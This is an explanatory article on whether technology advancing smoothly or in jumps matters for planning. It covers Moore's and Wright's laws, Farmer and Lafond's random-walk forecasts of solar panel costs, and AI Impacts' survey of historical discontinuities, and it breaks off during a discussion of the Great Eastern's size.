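# Does it matter for planning whether technology advances smoothly or in jumps?

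## What smooth and sudden progress mean for a plan

Technology forecasts estimate what a technology will do or cost in the future. Governments, companies and private buyers rely on them whenever they commit money or time to something that is still improving, such as computers, solar panels or AI systems. The most common method is trend extrapolation, which extends the past rate of change forward. Its critics say that the important changes come in jumps, which no trend line shows beforehand. Some plans are the same whether progress is smooth or sudden, so being right about how technology advances is not enough to know how to plan, though both camps tend to assume it is.

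An everyday example is deciding when to replace an ageing laptop. The owner can buy a new one now, or use the old one for longer and then get a faster machine for the same money. The month of purchase matters little if laptops improve slightly every month, but it matters a good deal if they stay the same for two years and then improve greatly overnight.

Economists have studied the same choice in firms. *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2021) traces this work to Joseph Schumpeter and to Nathan Rosenberg, a historian of technology. Rosenberg argued in 1976 that the best time to adopt an invention depends heavily on when people expect it to improve and by how much. A firm that expects something better soon has reason to delay buying, which may help to explain why steam engines spread so slowly in shipping.

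### Speed, smoothness and predictability

People often confuse speed, smoothness and predictability when they argue about progress. Speed is how much a technology improves in a year. Progress is smooth if its next values lie close to the extended past trend, whether that trend is fast or slow. It is predictable if anyone can tell in advance, by any method, where the next value will fall.

A discontinuity, or jump, is a sudden gain far above the past trend, unlike smooth progress. Researchers measure its size by how many years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate. If computers have doubled in speed every two years and the next model is 32 times as fast as the last, it has made five doublings at once, which is a ten-year jump. Jumps of more than ten years seem to be rare, according to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an analysis of whether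 artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do) will arrive suddenly.

Progress can be both fast and smooth. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, and every new value may still fit the trend. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes fast but continuous progress in AI from discontinuous progress, because people often conflate them. *Continuity assumptions*, another essay on AI, contrasts a true step, where a value changes with nothing in between, with a very steep slope that only looks like a step at low resolution. Someone who checks every week, rather than once a year, can tell the two apart and may have time to react to the slope.

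Progress can also come in steps and be easy to predict. Hagspiel (2011), in *Flexibility in Technology Choice*, a doctoral thesis on the timing of investments, gives the example of Apple's iPod Nano, a music player that the company updated every year from 2006. The product on the shelf stayed the same for about twelve months and then improved in a day. A straight line through the successive models would have been wrong for most of the year, while a shopper with a calendar would have known roughly when to wait. (A yearly step of the usual size is not a jump in the sense above, since it keeps to the past rate.)

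Smooth progress can still surprise planners. Many technologies grow exponentially for years and then level off near some physical limit, forming an S-shaped curve. It is very hard to tell from early data where that ceiling lies, and Hagspiel warns that firms which assume exponential improvement will continue forever will make serious mistakes about when to adopt. For much the same reason, one proposal in the dispute over AI is to replace the terms "continuous" and "discontinuous" with "regular" and "irregular".

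### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If it starts at x₀ and doubles every d years, its value after t years is x₀ × 2^(t/d). For example, if computers score 100 on a speed test today and their scores double every two years, they will score 141 after one year, 200 after two, 400 after four and 3,200 after ten.

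On an ordinary chart, these numbers make a curve that looks flat for a while and then very steep. The steep part can easily look like a sudden change, even though the growth rate never changed. A logarithmic chart gives every doubling the same height, so the rise from 100 to 200 takes up as much room as the rise from 1,600 to 3,200. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, faster growth as a steeper line, and a jump as a break in the line.

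The most famous line of this kind is Gordon Moore's. In the mid-1960s Moore was director of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he plotted the number of components on a chip at the lowest cost per component, drew a line through five points from between 1959 and 1964, and extended it to 1975. Along the line, the number of components doubled every year, reaching 65,000 in 1975. EEJournal points out that Moore's vertical axis was logarithmic, so each equal step stood for a doubling.

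Ten yearly doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the forecast of 65,000 components for 1975 implies a starting point of about 64 in 1965. If the number had doubled every two years, it would have reached only about 2,000 by 1975. The forecast would then have been about 32 times too high because of a wrong estimate of speed, even with no jump in progress. *Moore's Law proposed (Gordon E. Moore)*, from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, reproduces the passage in which Moore called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

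The projection held for the ten years. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, noted that the industry had reached it, and he slowed the rate for the future to a doubling every two years. People now know Moore's law in this form. Intel's *Press Kit* describes it as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, with little rise in cost. People often extend it to price-performance, the computing power or storage that a fixed sum of money buys. Moore's law is an observation about an industry, not a law of nature, and the industry helped keep it true. The Computer History Museum calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip makers treated it as a target and expected their engineers to make the breakthroughs needed to meet it. A smooth trend for the whole industry can therefore depend on many separate inventions, each of which may have looked sudden to the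 people working on it.

AI forecasts use two further measures, compute and benchmark scores. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Benchmark scores can mislead about whether progress is smooth or sudden, because they cannot pass 100% and so must flatten near the top even if the systems keep improving steadily.

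### What a planner needs from a forecast

A planner usually starts with one central figure, such as the year when a laptop that can edit film will cost less than $500, or the amount of storage $500 will buy in 2030. Many plans also need the forecast spread, which is the range of outcomes the forecast allows. Two forecasters may both name 2030 as the most likely year for the cheap film-editing laptop, while one allows 2029 to 2031 and the other 2027 to 2040. The difference may not matter to a film student who can wait indefinitely, but a school that has promised its pupils such laptops by 2032 should probably make other arrangements if it believes the second forecaster.

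The possibility of jumps mostly affects a plan through the range of outcomes it considers. Even an unlikely jump can deserve attention if its consequences would be large. For example, according to AI Impacts, some of the outcomes that people worry about with AI arguably require a large discontinuity, so the importance of planning for them depends on how likely one is.

Warning, the time between the first sign of a change and the change itself, also matters for a plan. A model by Décamps and colleagues shows how much a planner can do with warning alone. In the model, a firm doesn't know when a breakthrough will come, so it uses market conditions as a leading indicator to decide whether to invest in today's technology or wait. Developers will produce the breakthrough once conditions are good enough to repay their costs, but the firm doesn't know how good they must be. While the market keeps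 reaching new highs, the breakthrough could come at any moment, and the firm does best to wait. Once the market falls from a high, the firm knows that no breakthrough will come until the market recovers, so it should buy the old technology then if conditions are still good enough to make it profitable.

How much it matters whether progress is smooth or sudden depends on the decision, and most obviously on its lead time, the time between committing to something and being able to use it. Lead time is a few days for a laptop and years for a power station or a large computing centre. A buyer with a short lead time can watch the market and respond after a jump, without a forecast. Six months' warning is practically useless to a planner who needs three years to build.

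A second feature is whether the planner can undo the choice. Someone who rents a computer by the month can swap it when a better one appears, so a bad choice does little harm. A purchase is harder to reverse. Economists compare the freedom to postpone such a purchase to a financial option, a right to buy that the holder gives up by using it. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) analyses a firm that cannot reverse its choice and knows neither how soon improvements will come nor how large they will be. Balcer and Lippman had earlier found that a firm in a similar position should switch only when its equipment has fallen behind the best available by more than a certain amount. Hagspiel adds that this amount depends on the pace of progress and the time since the last innovation.

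The last consideration is how much someone loses by acting too early compared with acting too late. A laptop buyer usually loses little either way, but 2026 was an exception. Demand from AI companies had pushed up component prices, and by October buyers who waited could expect their money to buy less, rather than more as usual. Worldwide shipments of personal computers fell 20.1% in the third quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026), partly because manufacturers and dealers had already stocked up ahead of the price rises. Kobie (2026), in *Gartner*, reported a fall of nearly a quarter, based on a rival firm's count. TechRadar's *Analyst predicts laptop makers 'may be forced to pass more costs on'* suggested that buying at once could be the smart move. For those buyers, the direction of prices over the next few months mattered more than whether technology was advancing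 smoothly or in jumps.

### Same average speed, different shape

People who expect technology to advance in jumps often also expect it to advance faster, so it is hard to tell which belief their plans depend on. A planner can separate the two by holding the average speed of progress fixed, changing only whether it is smooth or sudden, and checking whether the best decision changes. If it doesn't, the planner can set aside the question of jumps and work on estimating the speed.

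Take two imaginary lines of computers, always sold at the same price. Both improve sixteenfold in eight years.

| Years from now | Smooth: doubles every two years | Stepped: quadruples every four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 16 |

Suppose a buyer would keep an old machine for another year if the new one would be at least twice as good by then. In year 3, the new machine will improve by 41% within a year on the smooth path, so the buyer should purchase immediately. On the stepped path it will become four times as good, so the buyer should wait. In year 4, the buyer should purchase on either path. A laboratory that signs a contract today for the best machine available in year 8 will get the same computer on both paths, so the shape of progress doesn't matter for that contract, however large the steps are.

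The stepped buyer in year 3 does well by waiting only because a large step is due on a known date. Suppose the fourfold steps still came every four years on average, but at random, with the same chance at every moment. The buyer would then have about a 22% chance of seeing a step in the next twelve months and a 78% chance of waiting the year without one. Many people would buy immediately at those odds, as they would on the smooth path.

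Hagspiel works through a fuller version, in which a consumer is deciding when to buy a music player. Each release adds the same amount of quality, and the consumer buys once and keeps the device. The average gap between releases is always 1.93 years, and only the regularity of the gaps varies. In the most regular case, a new release is very unlikely in the first year after the last one and fairly likely from then on, and the consumer should buy at the first release. When the gaps are somewhat less regular, the consumer should wait for the second. If the chance of a release is the same at every moment, as most earlier models assumed, the consumer should wait for the sixth. Regularity favors buying earlier because the consumer can be confident just after a release that nothing better is coming soon, whereas under a constant chance something better could arrive at any time.

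Hagspiel's counts of releases are safer to rely on than the printed waiting times in years, which range from about 2.9 to 5.7 for the more regular schedules and are 6 for the constant chance. With an average gap of 1.93 years, six releases would take about 11.6 years. A later journal article, *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (2015), also varies the regularity of the gaps while keeping their average fixed, and the best date again moves, earlier in some cases and later in others. These results are about invented buyers, and the size of the effect depends a lot on the rule that they may buy only once. A consumer who could trade the device in at the next release would presumably have much less reason to wait for the sixth.

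## Solar panels: planning on a falling cost

The price of solar panels has been falling since the 1950s. In 2013 dollars, a panel that could produce one watt in full sunlight cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Over the same decades, the price of coal went up and down without a lasting trend, and nuclear power became more expensive. A government or company choosing between them has to decide how far to count on solar's price continuing to fall, and the power stations it builds will run for decades.

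Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, probably made the strongest statistical case for planning on such trends. They extended the past cost trends of dozens of technologies, measured how far off the resulting forecasts were, and used those errors to estimate a range for future solar panel costs.

### A random walk with drift

Their model describes the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, because equal steps in a logarithm are equal percentage changes. Each year the logarithm, y, moves by a fixed amount plus a random one:

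y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + n

The fixed amount, μ, is the drift, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The random amount, n, is that year's shock, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, the volatility. For solar panels the drift is −0.10, a fall of about 9.5% a year. The volatility is 0.15, so in about two years out of three the price is within roughly 15% of what the drift alone would give.

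A more familiar method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of all past prices and extend it. Suppose the price falls by 30% in a year when the trend implied a 10% fall. A forecaster with a fitted line expects the price to return to somewhere near the line. In a random walk, the extra fall is permanent, so the next forecast applies the old drift to the new, lower price. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

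The forecaster estimates the drift from only the first and last data points, subtracting the first logarithm of cost from the last and dividing by m, the number of yearly changes on record. To estimate the volatility, the forecaster subtracts the drift from each yearly change, squares the results, adds them up, divides by m − 1 and takes the square root. The central forecast for the logarithm of cost h years ahead is today's logarithm plus h times the drift.

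This forecast can be wrong for two reasons. New shocks will accumulate over the h years, and the estimate of the drift may be off, an error that grows with every year ahead. If the shocks are independent of one another, the variance of the forecast error (the square of its standard deviation) is

K² × (h + h²/m)

The h term comes from new shocks, and the h²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. For a 20-year forecast based on 33 yearly changes, the two terms are 20 and about 12. With only five yearly changes, they would be 20 and 80, so most of the uncertainty would be about the average speed of progress. Estimating K as well multiplies the average squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which matters only for short records.

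### The test on 53 technologies

To test whether real errors grow like this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past data. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from only the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated volatility so that they could pool results from technologies with erratic costs and those with steadier ones.

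The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Shocks seem to run in streaks, so that one bad year for costs tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each year's change include a fraction, θ, of the previous year's shock. The variance of the forecast error becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + θ² + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (h + h²/m) − 2θ]

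which reduces to the earlier formula when θ is zero. Most of the records are too short to estimate θ for each technology, so they used a single value of 0.63 for all of them. They picked it because it matched the pooled errors best, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. The average of the technologies' own estimates is only 0.25, and the errors are too spread out to fit that value. Still, one number had to fit twenty different horizons at once, and it did so well. Beyond about eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this.

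The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, which no forecaster at the time could have done. They dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity. A technology that got cheaper for six years and then more expensive for fifteen would have misled a real planner, but this selection tends to remove it from the test. They found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with random halves of the 53 they kept, but that cannot correct a bias that all 53 share.

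### Solar panels five and twenty years ahead

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes up to 2013. Putting their figures into the second formula gives these forecasts, in 2013 dollars per watt:

| | 5 years ahead (2018) | 20 years ahead (2033) |
|---|---|---|
| Median price | $0.50 | $0.11 |
| Standard deviation of the logarithm | 0.47 | 1.16 |
| Range with a 68% chance | $0.31 to $0.80 | $0.04 to $0.35 |
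| Range with a 95% chance | $0.19 to $1.28 | $0.01 to $1.12 |
| Chance of a higher price than in 2013 | 14% | 4% |

With independent shocks, the standard deviations would be only 0.36 and 0.85. The top of the 20-year range is about a hundred times the bottom, but most of the range lies below the starting price. A planner can be fairly confident that panels will be cheaper in 2033 than in 2013, but there is an even chance that they will cost less than $0.11.

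A planner can also use the model to compare solar with a competing technology. Farmer and Lafond imagined one that cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about eleven years, in 2024. Making the competing technology's cost more volatile does not change that date, but it makes the odds change more slowly before and after it.

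### Wright's law

In this model, costs fall with time alone, as in Moore's law. Under Wright's law, an older rule that goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, a product's cost instead falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production (the total ever made) doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), by Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, reports that solar panels become 23% cheaper with each doubling.

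Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 of the same 53 technologies, again making forecasts from past dates. For the Wright's law forecasts, they used the actual later production figures, a large advantage that a real forecaster would not have. Those forecasts were still only slightly better. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

The reason is that production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate and each doubling cuts the cost by a fixed share, the cost also falls at a steady rate, as in Moore's law. For solar panels, Wright's law implies a yearly fall of 0.121 in the logarithm of cost, the same as the fall measured directly from prices. Erratic factory output barely disturbs this steady fall, because one year's output is a small part of the total ever made. According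 to a formula that Lafond and colleagues derive, if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as the growth of annual production.

The difference between the two laws doesn't matter to a household buying panels for its roof, because its purchase is too small to affect the price. It does matter to a large government. Under Moore's law, the government can wait for cheap panels and lose only time. Under Wright's law, waiting helps only if someone else is buying, and a big order now makes later panels cheaper. The world had installed about 3,000 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity by early 2026, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). At 600 GW a year, that capacity would double in five years, and under Wright's law the price would fall by 23%. If governments doubled the pace of buying,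 this would take two and a half years.

This argument for buying early works only if producing more panels lowers their cost, and Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that it does. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so lower costs also increase production. They cite research on technologies whose costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

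### Scenarios that expected too little

Many official energy scenarios assumed much slower progress than either law implies. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes scenarios for each energy source in its annual *World Energy Outlook*. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, discusses Auke Hoekstra's well-known chart of these scenarios. In one of the agency's main scenarios, the solar capacity installed each year stayed roughly constant. Real installations grew rapidly, so the agency raised the starting point in each new edition and drew another flat line from it. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) describes a review of the outlooks since 1993, in which even the most progressive scenarios fell far short of solar's actual growth.

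Commercial forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected between 124 and 157 GW of new solar in 2021, and later raised the range to 160 to 209 GW, as PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* recounts. Wood Mackenzie thought installations would reach no more than 125 GW a year through 2024, but they reached about 135 GW in 2020, during the pandemic.

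The cost projections were worse. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. Nine research teams made them using integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, they fell by 80%, while the average projection implied a fall of 23%. A planner who started with the right cost in 2010 and used the average projection would therefore have overestimated the 2020 cost by a factor of almost four. Extending the long-run fall of about 10% a year would also have given too high a cost, but by a factor of less than two.

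The modellers call these numbers projections and do not intend them as forecasts. Many of their models include Wright's law, but a model that accounts for solar's future fall in cost may add panels faster than anyone could build them. To prevent this, modellers cap the rate of installation or set a floor below which costs cannot fall. Real costs have repeatedly fallen below those floors, and Way and colleagues know of no evidence for using such floors.

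### The savings from a fast transition

Way and three co-authors, including Farmer, then asked what these costs would mean for a decision about the whole energy system. They applied the version of Wright's law that Lafond and colleagues had tested to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water and electricity). For oil, coal and gas, they used a model in which prices fluctuate around a long-run average.

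They compared three paths up to 2070, all supplying the same energy services. Fossil fuels disappear by about 2050 in the fast transition and by about 2070 in the slow one, and continue to dominate in the third. For each path they simulated many possible futures for costs and added up the yearly bills, discounting later years because money spent later counts for less today. Compared with keeping fossil fuels, the fast transition saves an expected $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and about $5 trillion at 5%. The chance that the fast transition is cheaper is roughly 80% whatever the discount rate.

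The fast path costs less than the slow one mainly because its savings begin sooner. It needs more spending on electricity grids, about $670 billion in 2050 compared with $530 billion if fossil fuels continue, but the savings from cheaper energy are larger than this extra spending. Repeating the analysis with Moore's law led to similar conclusions, so the case for a fast transition does not depend on buyers being able to speed up learning.

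The fall in cost depends on installing the equipment. Way and colleagues forecast costs for amounts of deployment that they chose themselves. On the fast path, solar, wind and batteries keep growing for about a decade at rates somewhat below their long-run averages. Solar's average was 44% a year over three decades. Way and colleagues think this path is achievable, but probably only with policies that support demand.

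### Prices and deployment in 2025 and 2026

The average cost of installing solar fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures reported in Kizhakedath's *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* (2026). That is about 13% a year, more than twice as fast as any of the 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020.

Farmer and Lafond's model, with its 2013 figures, gives a median panel price of $0.22 for 2026 and a 95% range of $0.04 to $1.25. At the end of July 2026 the benchmark price for Chinese export panels was $0.109, according to *Chinese TOPCon module prices fall as high-efficiency supply adds pressure* (2026). That is about $0.08 in 2013 money, far below the median but well inside the range. The price was low partly because of technology, but weak demand and the clearing of unsold stock also pushed it down that month, according to Shanghai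 Metals Market's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026). Buyers elsewhere paid more, and Fazal (2026), in *Solar Panel Prices 2026*, puts the American price at $0.30, which is close to the forecast median after inflation.

Deployment is harder to forecast than cost, and simple trend extrapolation has done badly at it. In an appendix, Farmer and Lafond extended solar's growth of 42.5% a year and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2025 it was already supplying more than 8% of electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), so the IEA scenario looks too low. But that is only about 3% of all energy, and the extended trend would have required about 10% by then. (Farmer and Lafond warned that production was more likely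 than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and gave no error range for this forecast.)

Growth has since stopped, at least for now. The IEA expects the world to install 547 GW in 2026, down from 634 GW in 2025 and the first fall in more than a decade, as Øvrebø reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026). BloombergNEF cut its forecast from 649 GW in August to 556 GW in November. The main cause is that developers in China must now compete to sell their power instead of receiving fixed payments. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) also points to a surplus of midday electricity in a growing number of countries. Both forecasters expect installations in 2030 to be close to the 2025 level. Forecasts of flat installations were wrong for many years, but this time the forecasters have been revising their numbers downward.

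If annual solar installations stop growing, Wright's law and Moore's law will no longer give similar forecasts. The IEA expects about 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026), which would bring the total to a little over twice its present size. Under Wright's law, panels would become about 26% cheaper. Under Moore's law, with the drift that Lafond and colleagues measured, they would become about 52% cheaper in the same six years. At that rate of installation, solar would also fall well behind the fast transition, and the savings that Way and colleagues calculated depend on panels being installed, however cheap they become.

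### Jumps and reversals

Under the random walk, large jumps are almost impossible. With solar's drift and volatility, the chance that the price will halve in any one year is about 1 in 25,000. The chance of a ten-year jump, in which the price falls as much in one year as it usually does in ten, is about one in a billion. Thirty-three years of data are too few to check such small odds, so a planner whose decision depends on a jump of this kind shouldn't rely on them.

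Whether technology advances smoothly or in jumps matters less for long forecasts than for short ones. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of unusually frequent extreme errors. When they simulated technologies with much more extreme shocks, the forecasts got worse mainly at short horizons. Over twenty years many shocks add up, and a few dramatic years can produce much the same spread of outcomes as many moderate ones. A deeper problem is that the technology itself may change. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, warn that any formula for a technology's cost is likely to fail when that happens.

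Whether jumps would change a decision depends on how close the alternatives are in cost. Suppose a country buys the same quantity of panels every year for twenty years, starting at a price of 1. If the price falls smoothly at solar's usual rate, the total bill is 9.1. If the price instead stays flat for five years at a time and then drops by 39%, the average rate is the same, but the bill is 11.0 because each fall arrives later. If the price falls by 2.6% a year, as in the average model projection, the bill is 15.8. If the best alternative costs 13, solar is cheaper on either of the first two paths, and the country would reject it only if it relied on the slow projection. If the alternative costs 10, solar is cheaper only if its price falls smoothly at the usual rate.

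Prices can also go up for years. Solar panels became more expensive in the mid-2000s and again around 2022, both times because manufacturers were short of materials. Farmer and Lafond's spread already reflects the first of these episodes, which is one reason it is so wide. Suppose the price had risen by about 5% a year for five years after 2013, leaving it about twice as high as the old trend implied. Under the model, the chance of a reversal at least that large is about 6%. A forecaster who used only those five years would expect the price to rise by another 65% over the next ten, while one who used the whole record would expect it to fall by 55%. Longer records gave smaller errors in the tests on past data, so the second forecaster has the better method, although neither could be sure that the old trend would return.

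A rise in panel prices does more harm to a developer with a single project than to a country with a twenty-year programme. If a developer agrees on a price for its electricity today and buys the panels in three years, the model's central forecast is that the panels will be 26% cheaper by then, but there is about a one in five chance that they will cost more than they do now. Trade policy adds a risk that a worldwide average price does not show. Joule Post reports that American panel prices rose by 35.1% in the three months before new import measures were due to take effect on 4 December 2026, while European prices were falling. In the model, a rise that large over a whole year would happen less than once in two centuries. A fixed-price supply contract or spare money in the budget would have helped an American developer with panels still to buy that autumn more than a better estimate of the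 trend.

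## Thirty-eight historical trends searched for jumps

A single record such as solar's 33 years of prices is too short to show how often a technology leaps decades ahead of its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searches for such leaps over much longer periods. The group, which studies how AI might develop, expanded it until 2020. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings since ancient Egypt to the energy of particle accelerators. The researchers wanted a baseline for judging whether AI will advance suddenly, but most of the trends have nothing to do with computers.

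### Converting a jump into years

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of sudden progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward for good examples, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. For each suggestion they took up, they looked for a measurable quantity with a historical record. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, a machine that separates cotton fibres from their seeds, they looked for the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day and the cost of cleaning it. About fifty suggestions remain unexamined or unfinished, partly because data are hard to find.

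For each point in a record, the researchers estimated how fast the technology had been improving beforehand. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats the past trend as linear (rising by the same amount each year) or exponential, unless the data clearly follow some other curve. If it is hard to tell, the trend counts as exponential. The past rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period, which is also how Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift in solar prices. When progress speeds up, the researchers recognise a new, faster trend only after two fast points in a row. The estimates depend heavily on the researchers' judgment of where a trend begins and which curve fits it.

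They calculate the size of a jump, in years, as

(progress since the last point ÷ past progress per year) − years since the last point

In the group's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. It now stands at 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.

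The imaginary computers that quadrupled every four years would score zero, because each new model brings four years of progress after a four-year wait. The size of a jump also depends heavily on how slow earlier progress was. If the technology in the example had been gaining 20 units a year, the same 200 units would have been a jump of only five years. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, which had hardly risen since the pyramids, but only 54 years ahead of the trend in the tallest freestanding structures that existed at the time.

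Sparse or erratic records can produce large jumps by accident, so a researcher judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. The group calls jumps that met this standard "robust", and the Eiffel Tower's jump did not meet it.

### How often the trends jumped

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a century. Many of these jumps are doubtful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists only ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

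Robust jumps of more than a century occurred in 12 of the 38 trends. On average, they made up 14% of a trend's total progress, or 38% in those 12 trends. The rest of the progress in those 12 included smaller or less certain jumps.

These numbers are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to jump. AI Impacts describes them as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some records cover only a short period, so the search may also have missed a few jumps. A yearly rate is even less certain. The average trend had a robust century-sized jump about once in a thousand years, or 0.1% a year. Pooling the years of all the trends gives about 0.02%, largely because ancient buildings contribute thousands of years with very few records. The chance of such a jump during a ten-year plan would be about 1% at the first rate and 0.2% at the second. A planner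 with no specific reason to expect a jump can probably ignore the chance of one, unless its consequences would be very severe.

The frequency of jumps also varied with what was being measured. Sixteen of the trends track a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, that is useful but not its whole purpose. These averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measure how well a product does its main job had a jump of more than a century. Grace suggests that jumps may be rarer where more people work directly on improving the measure, but did not test this. If that is right, the things buyers care about most should improve more smoothly than the records that make headlines.

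### Telegraph cables and nuclear bombs

Until the first telegraph cable under the Atlantic in 1858, all messages between Europe and North America went by ship, and the fastest ships took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed of a 140-character message. The fastest ships sped up from about 11 knots in 1841 to about 14 in 1856, or roughly a fifth of a knot a year. The cable carried a message at about 455 knots, 2,085 years ahead of a linear trend.

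The cable was far less useful than you would expect from this number. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so according to Grace, a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The cable failed completely after six weeks, and a merchant who had reorganised his business around it would have had to wait for ships again until 1866, when a second, much faster cable produced another jump, of 1,335 years.

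Nuclear weapons were the largest jump of the four cases described here. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice. The first nuclear bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend and more than 3,000 years ahead of the other curves the group tried.

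There was no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 with development included, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. The comparison is rough, and it makes conventional bombs look cheaper than they were because it counts only the explosive. Still, the change in 1945 was enormous for an air force that could fly only a few planes to a target, though there may have been no change for one with plenty of planes and a limited budget.

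### A superconductor that broke the trend

Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (K), about four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years researchers found materials that worked at gradually higher temperatures, and theory seemed to set a limit of about 30 K. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35 K, and in 1987 a related one reached 93 K. The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the 1987 discovery as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at that rate.

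Such a jump could be a single lucky find or the start of faster progress. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. A planner might therefore expect fast progress to continue after a jump, although Grace warns that this was a quick observation that needs checking.

For superconductors it was good advice for only a few years. By 1993 the record at ordinary pressure was 133 K, so it had risen by 14 K a year since 1986. Someone who extended that rate would have expected superconductors to work at room temperature by about 2004. Instead, the record stood for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Researchers in Texas finally raised it to 151 K in 2026, as Sabine's Newsletter reports. That is an average gain of 0.55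 K a year since 1993, not much faster than before the jump. (Some materials work at higher temperatures under extreme pressure, which is of little use for a power cable.)

### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The Great Eastern, a passenger ship launched in 1858, had about six times the volume of any other ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the largest ships of the Royal Navy, because there is no long record for ships in general. The comparison is probably fair, since the largest ship in the world three years before the Great Eastern was only slightly bigger than the navy's largest. The navy's largest ship in 1852 had a capacity of 3,759 tons by an old measure of cargo space, and the Great Eastern had 22,990. Measured against an exponential trend, the Great Eastern was 416 years early by capacity and 407 years early by weight.

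However, the navy's ships had been growing at an increasing rate, and a hyperbola describes their growth well:

1/tonnage³ = c × (1869 − year)

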